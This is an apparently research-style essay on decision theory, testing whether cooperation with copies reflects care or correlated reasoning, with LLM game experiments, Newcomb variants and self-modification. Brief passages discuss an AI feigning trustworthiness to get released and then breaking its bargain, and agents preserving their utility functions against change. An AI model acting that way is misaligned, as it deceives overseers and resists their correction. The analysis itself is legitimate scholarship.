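An agent that starts to cooperate with its copy may have begun to care about the copy, or to treat its own choice as evidence about the copy's. The choice alone doesn't show which, because the advantage of cooperating has the same form in both cases: −1 + 2*w* for a CDT agent that weights the copy's payoff by *w*, and −1 + 2*r* for a selfish EDT agent.

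The formulas match because the game is symmetric. The altruist multiplies *w* by 2, the amount the copy gains when the altruist cooperates, and the EDT agent multiplies *r* by 2, the amount the agent gains when the copy cooperates. An experimenter could make these two gains different, but then the players would face different problems, and the agent might no longer expect the copy to make the same choice.

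An agent can also have both motives. Suppose it follows EDT and gives the copy's payoff a weight of *w*. Cooperating changes its own expected payoff by −1 + 2*r*. It changes the copy's by 2 − *r*, because the copy gains 2 from the agent's cooperation but is also more likely, by *r*, to pay the cost of 1 for cooperating itself. The total advantage of cooperating is then:

**−1 + 2*r* + *w*(2 − *r*)**

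If *w* and *r* are both 0.3, the agent cooperates because cooperating has an advantage of 0.11, although either motive alone would give −0.4. A single choice to cooperate therefore fits many combinations of care and dependence. To tell their effects apart, an experimenter has to change one and hold the other fixed.

### Letting a coin choose for the copy

Suppose the copy is still in the other room and collects its payoff as before, but a fair coin chooses its move, and the agent knows this. The agent's choice is no evidence about the coin, and the coin doesn't compute the agent's decision function, so *r* is 0 under every decision theory. The agent has no reason to care more or less about the copy than before. An altruist with *w* above one half therefore still cooperates, while a selfish agent defects whatever its decision theory.

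| Agent | Against an exact copy | When a coin chooses the copy's move |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic CDT (*w* = 0.6) | Cooperates (+0.2) | Cooperates (+0.2) |
| Selfish CDT | Defects (−1) | Defects (−1) |
| Selfish EDT | Cooperates (+1) | Defects (−1) |
| Selfish FDT | Cooperates (+1) | Defects (−1) |

The coin should replace the copy's choice, not the copy. If a stranger took the copy's place, an agent that cares only about its copies would defect, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the agent was selfish.

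Cooperating when the coin chooses is evidence that the agent cares about the copy, but it doesn't show that the agent follows CDT. An EDT agent with *w* = 0.6 would also cooperate in both columns. Lowering the benefit of cooperation from 2 to 1.5 distinguishes the two altruists. When the coin chooses, both now defect, because cooperating is worth −1 + 0.6 × 1.5 = −0.1 relative to defecting. Against an exact copy, the CDT altruist still values cooperating at −0.1, so it defects. The EDT altruist cooperates, because it gains 0.5 for itself and values the copy's gain of 0.5 at 0.3, for a total of 0.8. Distinguishing EDT from FDT requires a different problem, such as XOR blackmail.

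### Revealing the other player's move

A related test is to tell the agent what the other player has done. A selfish EDT agent then defects whatever the other player did, as it did when asked Binmore's two questions, whereas a CDT agent with a fixed *w* above one half cooperates. This test also detects conditional kindness, which the coin test can miss. Someone who wants to help only those who choose to help them might defect when a coin chooses, as a selfish EDT agent does, but would cooperate if told that the other player had freely cooperated.

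Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, discusses a prisoner's dilemma experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky in which participants sometimes learned the other player's move before choosing. Participants defected 97% of the time when told that the other player had defected and 84% when told that the other player had cooperated, but only 63% when told nothing.

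Fixed altruism can't easily explain these figures. If each person chose consistently, at most 19% (3% + 16%) would have cooperated after hearing at least one of the two moves. Yet 37% cooperated when they didn't know the other player's move, so many people apparently cooperated only because they didn't know it. EDT could explain this, but the usual explanation is that people reason badly under uncertainty. Oesterheld himself doubts that people have strong evidential intuitions in everyday life.

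Updateless agents complicate this test. In Oesterheld's example, twenty people play a game by post, and a postal worker with an excellent record of prediction tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. An EDT agent who hears this defects. But every player hears a similar prediction and reasons the same way, which is why the predictions come true. The players would have done better if they had all adopted a policy of cooperating whatever they heard. A selfish UDT agent may therefore cooperate after hearing such a prediction, as an altruist would. It would still defect when a coin chooses the other player's move, since the result of the coin toss doesn't depend on anyone's policy.

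An even simpler test is the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give away and the other can only receive it. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, and o1 cooperated less. But o1 was also less generous in the dictator game, where the recipient makes no choice that could correlate with the model's. A different view of correlated choices therefore can't explain the whole pattern. The models may differ in how much they favour the other player, or in how strong their habit of generosity is.

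### Other reasons an agent might start cooperating

An agent may begin to cooperate without changing its values or its decision theory. It may have come to believe that its twin is more likely to make the same choice, which can be enough to make a selfish EDT agent cooperate. An observer can check for this by asking what odds the agent would accept on a bet that the two choices will match.

Repeated play can produce the same formula. Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability *d*, and that the other player cooperates until the agent defects and never afterwards. An agent that always cooperates gets 1 per round, for an expected total of 1/(1 − *d*). One that defects gets 2 in the first round and nothing after that. The advantage of cooperating, divided by the expected number of rounds, is −1 + 2*d*. A selfish CDT agent therefore cooperates if another round is more likely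 than not, because defecting would cause the other player to stop cooperating.

A known final round removes this motive. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models played games that included a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In a representative case, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, as a player might if it cooperated only for the sake of later rounds. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and kept cooperating after the other player had defected. Correlation explains this poorly, since a player that has just defected while Claude cooperated is evidently not matching Claude's choices. Concern for the other player or a trained habit of being nice would explain it better.

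A binding commitment works by changing the payoffs. If both players sign a contract that fines defectors 2 units, cooperating is better by 1 whatever the other player does, and every theory recommends it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* compares four mechanisms that help selfish players cooperate. It includes a proof that any of the four can sustain an outcome as an equilibrium if every player strictly prefers that outcome to a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone). None of the mechanisms requires a player to value anyone else's welfare.

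An agent may also cooperate out of trained habit, without weighing the payoffs. An experimenter can test for this by raising a cooperator's own loss from 1 to 3 while leaving the other player's gain at 2. Mutual cooperation then gives each player −1, which is worse than mutual defection. An EDT agent defects even against an exact copy, and so does an altruist that values the other player's payoff no more than its own. An agent that still cooperates is probably following a habit or has misunderstood the game. Without neutral names for the options, a model might also choose "cooperate" because of how the word sounds. The experiments with 25 models used abstract labels in random order.

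### Nine language models and a similarity score

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on language models, holding the payoffs fixed and changing how similar the other player was said to be. Each model played a single prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here, with 1 added to every cell. The prompt told the model to maximise its own points and described the other agent's decision-making as similar to its own by some percentage, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Similarity meant that the two reasoned and reached conclusions alike on the same problem. The researchers took ten samples for each decision.

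Without any mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With the similarity score, the nine models behaved as follows:

| Models | Response as stated similarity rose from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rose from full defection to full cooperation |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defected |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated up to 70% of the time, at 80% similarity, then fell back to 0% |
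| GPT-4o | Chose nearly at random throughout |

The first six models behaved much as selfish EDT agents would. All six reached full cooperation at a similarity score somewhere between 60% and 80%. Similarity would have made no difference to selfish CDT agents, and altruists with a fixed *w* would have cooperated at every score or at none.

The similarity score at which an EDT agent should switch depends on what "80% similar" means. The models usually assumed that the other player would copy their choice with that probability and otherwise defect, which makes *r* equal to the score and puts the threshold at 50%. A few assumed that a player who didn't match would do the opposite, which puts the threshold at 75%. In one sample at 80%, Claude Haiku calculated 1.6 points for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, which is correct under the second assumption.

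Kundu and colleagues also varied the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by three or ten hardly changed behaviour, as expected. Raising the benefit of the other player's cooperation from 2 to 5 and then to 10 lowered the predicted threshold from 50% to 20% and then 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully once scores reached 10% to 30%. This is evidence against a mere habit of cooperating with similar agents, but not against altruism, because an altruist would also respond to a larger benefit.

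GPT-5.4 mini reasoned like a selfish CDT agent. Even at 100% similarity, it argued that defection was dominant and that the other player would see this too. Some of Claude Haiku's answers at 100% contained the same argument, while some at 80% treated the other player's choice as correlated with Haiku's. Haiku apparently used different rules on different occasions, so we can't infer a single decision theory from its average rate of cooperation.

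The researchers had another language model check each answer for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important for every model at every score. Superrational reasoning became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. These stated reasons fit selfish EDT better than altruism. But the researchers had instructed the models to maximise their own points, so the reasons show little about what the models would value without that instruction.

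The models' stated reasons may not be their real ones either, since a model's explanation can leave out something that affects its choice. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), Long and Teplica had models play a repeated public goods game, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pot. The models contributed different amounts when told they were playing against themselves, but they seldom mentioned this in their reasoning.

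Some models also cooperated in response to scores that carried no information. In one condition, Kundu and colleagues described the score as a comparison of random coin tosses or die rolls that had nothing to do with how either model reasons. Gemini and Claude Haiku responded to high scores anyway. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored the scores, though at 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. An EDT agent that understood where the score came from would have set *r* to 0 and defected. The models that cooperated may have believed that the score was informative, or the word "similar" may have prompted them to cooperate whatever they believed.

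The wording of the prompt also mattered. When it described similarity as "percent different" instead of "percent similar", Gemma cooperated only at 0% different, Claude Haiku always defected, and Gemini hardly changed. Neither a decision theory nor a concern for others should depend on whether the prompt uses "80% similar" or "20% different".

Beliefs about similarity also had a large effect. In another experiment, five of the models played each other using similarity scores based on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. When the score measured how often two models gave the same answers, they averaged 1.02 points, barely more than the 1 point for mutual defection. When each model judged the similarity for itself from the other's answers and explanations, they averaged 1.62. The models and payoffs were the same in both cases, but the models rated their similarity much higher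 than the rate at which their answers matched.

### Shared reasoning and shared identity

An agent might also care more about others that are more similar to it, as people often care more about relatives. If *w* rose with the similarity score, a CDT agent would switch from defecting to cooperating just as the six models did. To rule this out, an experimenter has to vary whether the other player is the same kind of agent separately from whether it chooses in the same way.

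Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) made this comparison in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study of seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices they expected to correlate with their own as with a correlated copy. Kundu and colleagues describe the result as cooperation that follows expected shared reasoning rather than shared model identity.

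This counts against the idea that models cooperate out of loyalty to their own kind. It doesn't establish that they all use the same non-causal decision theory, because they differed widely in other ways. For example, when told to be "rational", some models responded in opposite directions. CDT and EDT agents might do the same, since they disagree about what is rational.

Games in which both players want the same outcome provide a further check. Caring more about the other player gives neither a new reason to act, so altruism can't explain any improvement. *Do LLMs Beat Nash* (2026) reports experiments with such games. Knowing that the other player was the same model helped some models when they needed to make matching choices. It didn't help when they needed to make different ones, and could make results worse, since two copies tend to settle on the same option. The benefit didn't carry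 over reliably to larger teams or to games with more options.

### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

The hardest agents to classify are those whose new decision rule leads them to promote other agents' goals. Oesterheld starts from a game with twenty players, in which cooperating gives each of the other nineteen $2 and defecting gives the player $5. A selfish EDT player expects to gain 38*r* − 5 dollars by cooperating instead of defecting, where *r* measures how strongly each other player's choice depends on its own. It therefore cooperates if *r* is above about 0.13. With 2,000 players, the threshold would be about 0.00125. If the universe contains vast numbers of agents who reason somewhat alike, even a very weak dependence could favor cooperation.

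Suppose one such agent wants only to reduce suffering, and little suffering remains on its planet. It can reduce suffering by 1 more unit, or it can create a flourishing society with art and science, which agents elsewhere would value at 100 units. An agent beyond its reach that cares about art may have a similar choice, with little left to gain for art and a great deal of suffering it could easily relieve. If each can give up 1 unit to provide 100 for the other, the advantage of helping is −1 + 100*r*, so an EDT agent helps if *r* is above 0.01.

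Oesterheld concludes that such agents should "effectively adopt a new utility function in this universe", a weighted sum of the utility functions of everyone they cooperate with in this way. He called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality, but it is now usually known as evidential cooperation in large worlds. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of work on the subject, it is not currently one of the centre's research priorities.

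When the first agent stops fighting suffering and starts supporting art, its values stay the same. Its utility function still ranks complete outcomes by how much suffering they contain, including suffering on distant planets. It supports art because doing so is evidence that others are relieving suffering elsewhere. An observer on its planet might reasonably conclude that its values had changed. But if the agent learned that nobody else existed, or that nobody else reasoned as it does, it would go back to reducing suffering, while an agent that had come to value art for its own sake would keep supporting art.

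The coin test doesn't work well here. A coin removes the dependence between the agent and one local player, but the agent's choice may still be evidence about what distant agents do in similar situations. If it cares about what they do, it may cooperate with the coin player for that reason. An experimenter also can't rely on checking whether the recipients can return the help, because on Oesterheld's account the agent should help even those who never can. Its help is evidence that other agents will help it, even if it can't benefit them.

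An updateless agent is even harder to classify, because it might keep helping after learning that the others don't cooperate. But if its new goals were only a means to its old ones, the weight it gave to art would still depend on how many agents it thought cared about art and how closely their choices were tied to its own. By contrast, someone who loves art doesn't usually care less about it after hearing that fewer distant strangers do.

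### Cooperation without kindness

Soares, one of the two proposers of FDT, warns against expecting agents that follow FDT or UDT to be kind. Such an agent cooperates with its twin because doing so gets it more of what it wants, which could be paperclips. It defects against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock's move doesn't depend on what the agent does.

Soares allows for an exception, which also applies to the coin test. Suppose that 10% of the players an agent might meet are such rocks, and the other 90% cooperate only with agents that cooperate with them and would cooperate with a rock. With the payoffs used here, an agent that cooperates with everyone gets 1 on average. An agent that exploits the rocks gets 2 from each rock and at best 0 from everyone else, so it averages at most 0.2. A selfish FDT agent in this population therefore cooperates with rocks.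 Before interpreting cooperation with a coin player as care, an experimenter has to make sure that nobody else's treatment of the agent depends on whether it cooperates with the coin player.

People sometimes hope that an AI with alien goals would spare something for humanity because the two could have struck a bargain. Suppose that humans will release an AI if they think it likely enough to hand over half the universe afterwards. Let *p* be the probability that they release an AI that would keep the bargain, and *q* the probability that they release one that would break it. An AI that keeps the bargain gets an expected share of *p*/2 of the universe, and one that breaks it gets *q*. Keeping the bargain is therefore better for the AI only if *p* is more than twice *q*.

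Soares thinks humans would not meet this condition. If they can't tell which AIs would keep their word, *p* and *q* are about equal, and breaking the bargain yields twice as much. The AI would also have a strong incentive to look trustworthy whether or not it was. He suspects that humans who understood its mind well enough to tell the difference could use that understanding to build an AI that wanted good things for them in the first place.

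Some critics accept this argument for large shares of the universe but not for very small ones. They think an AI with alien goals might use between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources to benefit the people alive at the time, perhaps in a trade with another agent that cares about them. If it did so only because of the trade, its utility function would still give no weight to those people.

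## Whether the same values favour one decision theory

Some changes in an agent's choices correct a mistake by the agent's own standards. Suppose an EDT agent thinks its twin will match its choice with probability 0.7, but it miscalculates the expected payoffs and cooperates when EDT recommends defecting. Showing it the right calculation is enough to correct it. A switch from CDT to EDT is different, because a CDT agent that defects against its copy has applied its rule correctly. Anyone who calls the switch a correction has to show that CDT itself serves the agent's values badly.

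### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The best-known attempt to show this looks at the results. It takes its name from the taunt that one-boxers with a million dollars aim at two-boxers with a thousand: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? For the twins, it goes like this:

1. Two copies that cooperate get 1 each, and two copies that defect get 0 each.
2. Both pairs faced the same payoffs, and all four agents had the same utility function.
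3. If one rule predictably gives an agent more of what it wants than another rule does in the same situation, it is the better rule by the agent's own lights.
4. So a rule that cooperates with copies is better, by the agent's own lights, than one that defects.

Ian Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, warns against stating the argument in terms of expected returns. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is 90% reliable, the expected return is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. But expected return in this sense is evidential expected utility, and causalists deny that a rational agent maximises it. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers end up richer, and the proposed explanation is that they choose better.

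### The reply from unequal opportunities

Causalists offer a different explanation. Lewis argues in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. No million was available when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

Wells supports this with a variant of Newcomb's problem he calls Bluecomb. An observer puts a million dollars in the opaque box if the chooser has blue eyes and leaves it empty otherwise. Each month, blue-eyed Blue takes only that box and usually wins a million, while green-eyed Green takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000. Blue ends up much richer but leaves $1,000 behind every time. Green could not have done better. Wells thinks one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are like Blue. If the predictor scans brains for some property that one-boxers tend to have, it rewards people for having that property.

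The same reply applies to the twins. Each cooperator's partner also cooperated, so the cooperator got 1 but would have got 2 by defecting. Each defector's partner also defected, so the defector got 0 and would have got −1 by cooperating. Causalists can accept the second premise and still reject the conclusion, because the third premise compares rules "in the same situation" and they count the partner's move as part of the situation. On this view, the two pairs faced the same payoff table but were in different situations.

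Neal shows how the result can depend on which agents one compares. He imagines embezzlers from a single population who are paired at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used here, if a fraction *q* of them cooperate, cooperators average 2*q* − 1 and defectors average 2*q*, so the defectors are richer. Cooperators can come out ahead only if the players belong to groups with different rates of cooperation and meet others from their own group. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, in which 90% and 10% cooperate:

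| | Average for cooperators | Average for defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Group where 90% cooperate | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Group where 10% cooperate | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Both groups together | 0.64 | 0.36 |

Defectors do better than cooperators by 1 within each group, but cooperators do better overall because most of them come from the cooperative group. Neal thinks the comparison within a group is the one that matters, since players can't control which group they belong to.

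### Answers to the reply

If every pair of exact copies in a group runs a program that cooperates, the group contains no defectors who could have done better. Exact copying also makes the twins unlike Blue and Green. If Blue took both boxes, Blue would still have blue eyes and would still find the million, but two copies whose program defects would not have cooperative partners. Defenders of cooperation can therefore say that the partner's move comes from the program whose merits are in dispute, so it isn't luck that one agent has and another lacks.

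EDT does not give bad advice in Bluecomb either. Wells notes that people know their own eye colour, so taking one box gives them no further evidence about it, and EDT recommends taking both.

Arif Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, challenges the excuse that two-boxers had no opportunity to get the million. In a Frankfurt case, a person does something for their own reasons, but someone else was ready to make them do it if they had wavered. Advocates of these cases usually claim that the person had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this claim cannot also excuse the two-boxers in this way.

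Lewis himself did not think his reply should persuade one-boxers. He asked whether everyone ought to accept that a good enough predictor can arrange for irrational people to be rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. He found that a follower of EDT can consistently deny it. Suppose a predictor announces that it will leave a million for anyone it predicts will make the choice that EDT considers irrational:

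- If that choice is to take one box, then one-boxers can expect a million, so EDT recommends taking one box.
- If that choice is to take both boxes, then two-boxers can expect a million, so EDT recommends taking both.
- If EDT considers neither choice irrational, the predictor never leaves a million. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000, so EDT does consider taking one box irrational.

Each possibility contradicts itself, so the predictor cannot carry out its plan. A predictor can openly reward people for violating CDT but cannot reward them in this way for violating EDT. Lewis regretfully called the result a standoff. One-boxers can consistently say that two-boxers' relative poverty proves something, and two-boxers can consistently deny it.

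Both sides could agree that a fair comparison varies only the agent's choice and whatever that choice makes a difference to. But they would disagree about whether a twin's choice makes a difference to its copy's. The comparison between the pairs is fair if evidence or a shared computation counts as making a difference, but unfair if only causal influence does. The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument therefore persuades only people who already doubt that causal influence is all that matters.

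### A case where CDT pays to lose

A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem can at least say that there was no more money to win. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case where this excuse is less convincing, because the agent could have declined to take part and lost nothing.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right with probability 0.75, and the buyer knows all this. Whichever box the buyer chooses contains $3 with probability 0.25, so it is worth $0.75 on average and the buyer expects to lose $0.25. EDT therefore recommends buying neither.

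A CDT agent uses its credences about what is already in the boxes. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be its credences that the seller predicted it would buy the first or the second box, and *p*₀ its credence that she predicted it would buy neither. Then:

- the first box contains $3 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂
- the second box contains $3 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁

The three credences add up to 1, so these two probabilities add up to 1 + *p*₀, and at least one of them must be one half or more. Under CDT, the agent values that box at $1.50 or more and expects a profit of at least $0.50, so CDT recommends buying. Once the agent has paid, it takes its own choice into account and agrees that the box is worth only $0.75.

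An extra step turns the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, after the seller has made her prediction, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows it will follow CDT on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 by doing so. It therefore pays the $0.20, although it could have kept all its money by refusing both offers. An agent that followed EDT on Monday but knew it would follow CDT on Tuesday would pay too.

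A causalist would have to be very unpredictable to escape, because the seller needs only a slight advantage over guessing. If her accuracy is 0.55, she can still profit by putting between $2 and about $2.22 in the boxes instead of $3. A buyer could defeat her by tossing a coin, unless she can observe that it is doing so and then empties the boxes. A deterministic program cannot be unpredictable to a seller who has its source code, and the strict version of the twin dilemma involves such programs.

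Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, but they also describe a way to repair the theory: the agent could consider several sets of credences and judge each purchase by the set that makes it look worst. It would then buy neither box, but it would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defect against its twin, because those acts are better under every set of credences. The case therefore gives a causalist a reason to change how CDT handles uncertainty, but not necessarily to cooperate with copies.

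### Cases where EDT and FDT lose

EDT pays the $1,000 in XOR blackmail, although paying has no effect on whether there are termites. Wells offers another case against EDT, in which a fair coin determines what is in a box, so everyone has the same opportunities. The box contains a cheque for $6,000 if the coin lands heads and an invoice for $4,000 if it lands tails. The agent must take the box, but can take it for free or pay $3,000 for it, so paying looks absurd.

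A predictor then predicts whether the agent will pay for the box, and sets a light. The light is on if the box contains the cheque and the prediction is that the agent won't pay. It is off if the box contains the invoice and the prediction is that the agent will pay. Otherwise another coin toss decides. The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay a $2,000 fee to avoid seeing it. If the predictor is never wrong, EDT gives these values after a look at the light:

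| | Pay for the box | Take it for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

An EDT agent that looks therefore pays for the box whatever it sees, and loses $2,000 on average. If it foresees this, it pays the fee instead and takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* defends EDT by denying that Wells has described a single decision problem in which his claim is true. It derives four possible problems from his example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in all of them.

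FDT's best-known difficulty is "Bomb", a case from the philosopher William MacAskill. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill the agent if it takes that box, and taking the right box costs $100. A predictor put the bomb there because it predicted that the agent would take the right box, and it would have put nothing there if it had predicted otherwise. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent can see the bomb, but according to FDT, it should take the left box.

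FDT gives this advice because it evaluates the choice as the output of a function that the predictor has also computed. An agent that would take the left box almost always finds it empty and pays nothing, while an agent that would take the right box always pays $100. With an error rate of 10⁻²⁴, taking the left box has the smaller expected loss unless dying is worse for the agent than losing $10²⁶. Defenders of FDT can point out that agents that take the left box hardly ever see a bomb in it. Critics answer that this agent does see one, and could save its life for $100.

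Schwarz gives a less violent example. A man is deciding whether to have children, and he knows that having them would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather exist in misery than not exist. FDT tells him to have children, because if FDT recommended against it, he would probably never have been born. If he follows FDT, he ends up much worse off than a man in the same position who follows CDT.

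No theory can be immune to every such case. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that any theory does worse than some other theory in a problem that rewards agents for using the other one. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, claims more generally that for almost any two theories, each does better on average than the other in some cases. He describes a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. Counting the cases in which each theory does better would therefore settle the matter only if people agreed on which cases to count.

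### What the theories compare

The losses also depend on what one compares. We can compare two acts while holding the rest of the world fixed, compare the agents who actually face a choice, or compare policies fixed before anyone has predicted or observed anything. These methods favour different choices:

| What one compares | Twin dilemma | XOR blackmail, after the letter arrives | Bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
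| Acts, with the rest of the world held fixed | Defect | Refuse | Right box |
| Agents in that position, grouped by what they do | Cooperate | Pay | Right box |
| Policies fixed in advance, wherever the program runs | Cooperate | Refuse | Left box |

The methods in the three rows favour the choices of CDT, EDT and FDT respectively. In XOR blackmail, for example, recipients of the letter who pay are richer than those who refuse, because only the payers have sound houses. But if we also count the people who never receive a letter, a policy of paying costs more than a policy of refusing.

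Everyone agrees about the utilities in these cases. A sound house is worth more than one with termites, and 1 is more than 0. A utility function assigns numbers to complete outcomes, but it doesn't determine which outcomes to compare when judging a choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares try to find neutral ground by considering only "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in the dilemma at hand. They say FDT does at least as well as its rivals in all such problems. Schwarz answers that this moves the disagreement to the meaning of "depends". An EDT supporter can read it as evidential dependence, and a causalist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

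Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes with FDT, and that an engineer could reasonably care about this. But he would rather build a CDT agent that cares about others. If each twin cares about the other's payoff as much as its own, CDT recommends cooperating, and each twin gets 1, as selfish EDT twins do. The engineer has then improved the results by changing the agent's values rather than its decision theory.

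### Scoring a theory by imposing it on everyone

Sjölander proposes measuring a decision theory's performance by the average utility that would result if everyone in the population followed it. Sjölander frames this as the score a policy-maker would give a theory when considering whether to promote it through education or regulation.

He assumes that agents have correct beliefs about whatever their theory requires them to calculate, and that a theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to. Under these assumptions, he proves that CDT scores at least as well as EDT, and that his own theory, personal decision theory, scores at least as well as any other. Under personal decision theory, each agent maximises its own utility instead of the population average. For example, if smoking is better for 70% of people and worse for 30%, everyone smokes under CDT as he defines it, but only the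 70% smoke under personal decision theory. The result for personal decision theory relies on the strong assumption that each person knows exactly how each act would turn out for them.

Newcomb's problem can violate the second assumption, because the predictor may respond to the agent's decision theory. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to expect two-boxing if the policy-maker imposes CDT instead of EDT. If the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, then:

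**average advantage of imposing CDT = $1,000 − $1,000,000 × Δ**

CDT scores better when Δ is below 0.001. A predictor that looks only at age, sex and education would not detect the imposed change, so Δ would be 0 and CDT would score $1,000 higher. A predictor that can detect the theory from eye movements or brain activity might have a Δ near 1, and then EDT would score almost $1,000,000 higher.

The measure is clear, but it doesn't settle what a single agent should do. Sjölander's models assume that agents act independently, so the models don't cover the twin dilemma. If we extended the measure to pairs of exact copies, imposing EDT would raise the average from 0 to 1, since the policy-maker would change both copies in each pair. A causalist can welcome this policy because it causes both twins to cooperate, and still hold that one twin deciding for itself should defect.

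### How the predictor works

Neal's August 2026 analysis of Newcomb's problem defends CDT by asking how anyone could make the predictions. One realistic method is to sort people into categories and use statistics on how others in each category have chosen. Neal thinks people should then take both boxes. He supports this with an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most of the population would take one box and otherwise leaves everyone's empty. Everyone's opaque box holds the same amount, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. But participants who see themselves as typical take their own choice as evidence of what the majority would do, so EDT recommends that they take one box.

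Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require a detailed simulation of the person's thoughts. CDT would then recommend taking one box to a participant who wants the real person to be rich, because the participant might be the simulation. He concludes that CDT gives the right answer under both methods. If he is right, the strong intuition for taking one box when the predictor is almost never wrong is not evidence against CDT, because CDT also recommends taking one box in that case.

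This is a good answer to one source of support for EDT, but it is weaker when the players are exact copies. The argument from simulation does not apply to twins that each want only their own payoff. Neal recommends defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, but his players are people who only roughly resemble one another. He sets aside AIs running on digital computers, whose choices a predictor could copy perfectly, and says it isn't clear that the correct decision for them is the same as for humans.

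### When a switch counts as improved reasoning

Calling a switch from CDT to EDT "improved reasoning" implies that the agent has found a better way to get what it already wanted. That is true if we judge a decision theory by how much pairs of copies get when both follow it, but false if we judge it by how much one twin gets with the other's choice held fixed. Both standards use the same utility function, so anyone who calls the switch an improvement has to defend their choice of standard on other grounds.

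People who favour one decision theory might appeal to judgements about particular cases, to general principles such as dominance, or to the purpose the agent is being built for. An engineer who expects to run many copies of a program, and wants them to do well as a group, has a good reason to judge the program by how pairs of copies fare. But that reason depends on the engineer's aims and expectations, and a selfish twin that knows only its own payoffs need not share it. The twin also can't settle the matter by working out which theory would get it a higher payoff, because it would have to use some decision theory to do so.

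## Whether an agent would change its own decision theory

An agent that can rewrite its own program can evaluate a change of decision theory like any other act, but it has to do so with its current theory. Under some theories, the best choice is to adopt a different one, even though the agent's utility function stays the same.

### Why an agent would protect its utility function

The best-known argument about self-modification concerns goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, claims that almost all sufficiently powerful AI systems will want to preserve their utility functions, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. An agent that loves books would refuse a change that made it want to burn them, even if its future self would enjoy doing so.

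Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. At each step, their agent chooses an act and also the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. Its choice depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A "hedonistic" agent scores future events by whatever utility function it will have at the time. It therefore gives itself a function that is always at its maximum. A chess program of this kind might find a bug that lets it type in a command setting its own utility to 1, and then stop caring about chess.
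- An "ignorant" agent scores events by its current utility function, but assumes that its current policy will go on choosing its acts whatever it does to itself. It is indifferent to rewrites and may damage itself by accident.
- A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts its future acts from the policy it will actually have.

The realistic agent evaluates an act like this, where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later utility:

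**value of an act = expected value of (current utility of what happens next + *γ* × value, by the current utility function, of continuing with the policy the act installs)**

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose acts that are just as good by its original utility function, in any situation the agent actually reaches. The chess program would leave its utility function alone, because a program that counted every result as a success would win fewer games.

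This reasoning doesn't apply to an agent's decision rule. A successor with the same utility function but a different rule would still pursue what the agent wants, and may get more of it. The agent has a reason to keep its rule only if it expects no alternative to do better.

The theorem also assumes that what the agent observes depends on its acts in the world but not on its rewrites of itself. This is reasonable if nobody can look inside the agent. The assumption fails if a predictor reads the agent's program or someone copies it, and those are the cases in which the agent can benefit from changing its decision rule.

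### Before and after the copy exists

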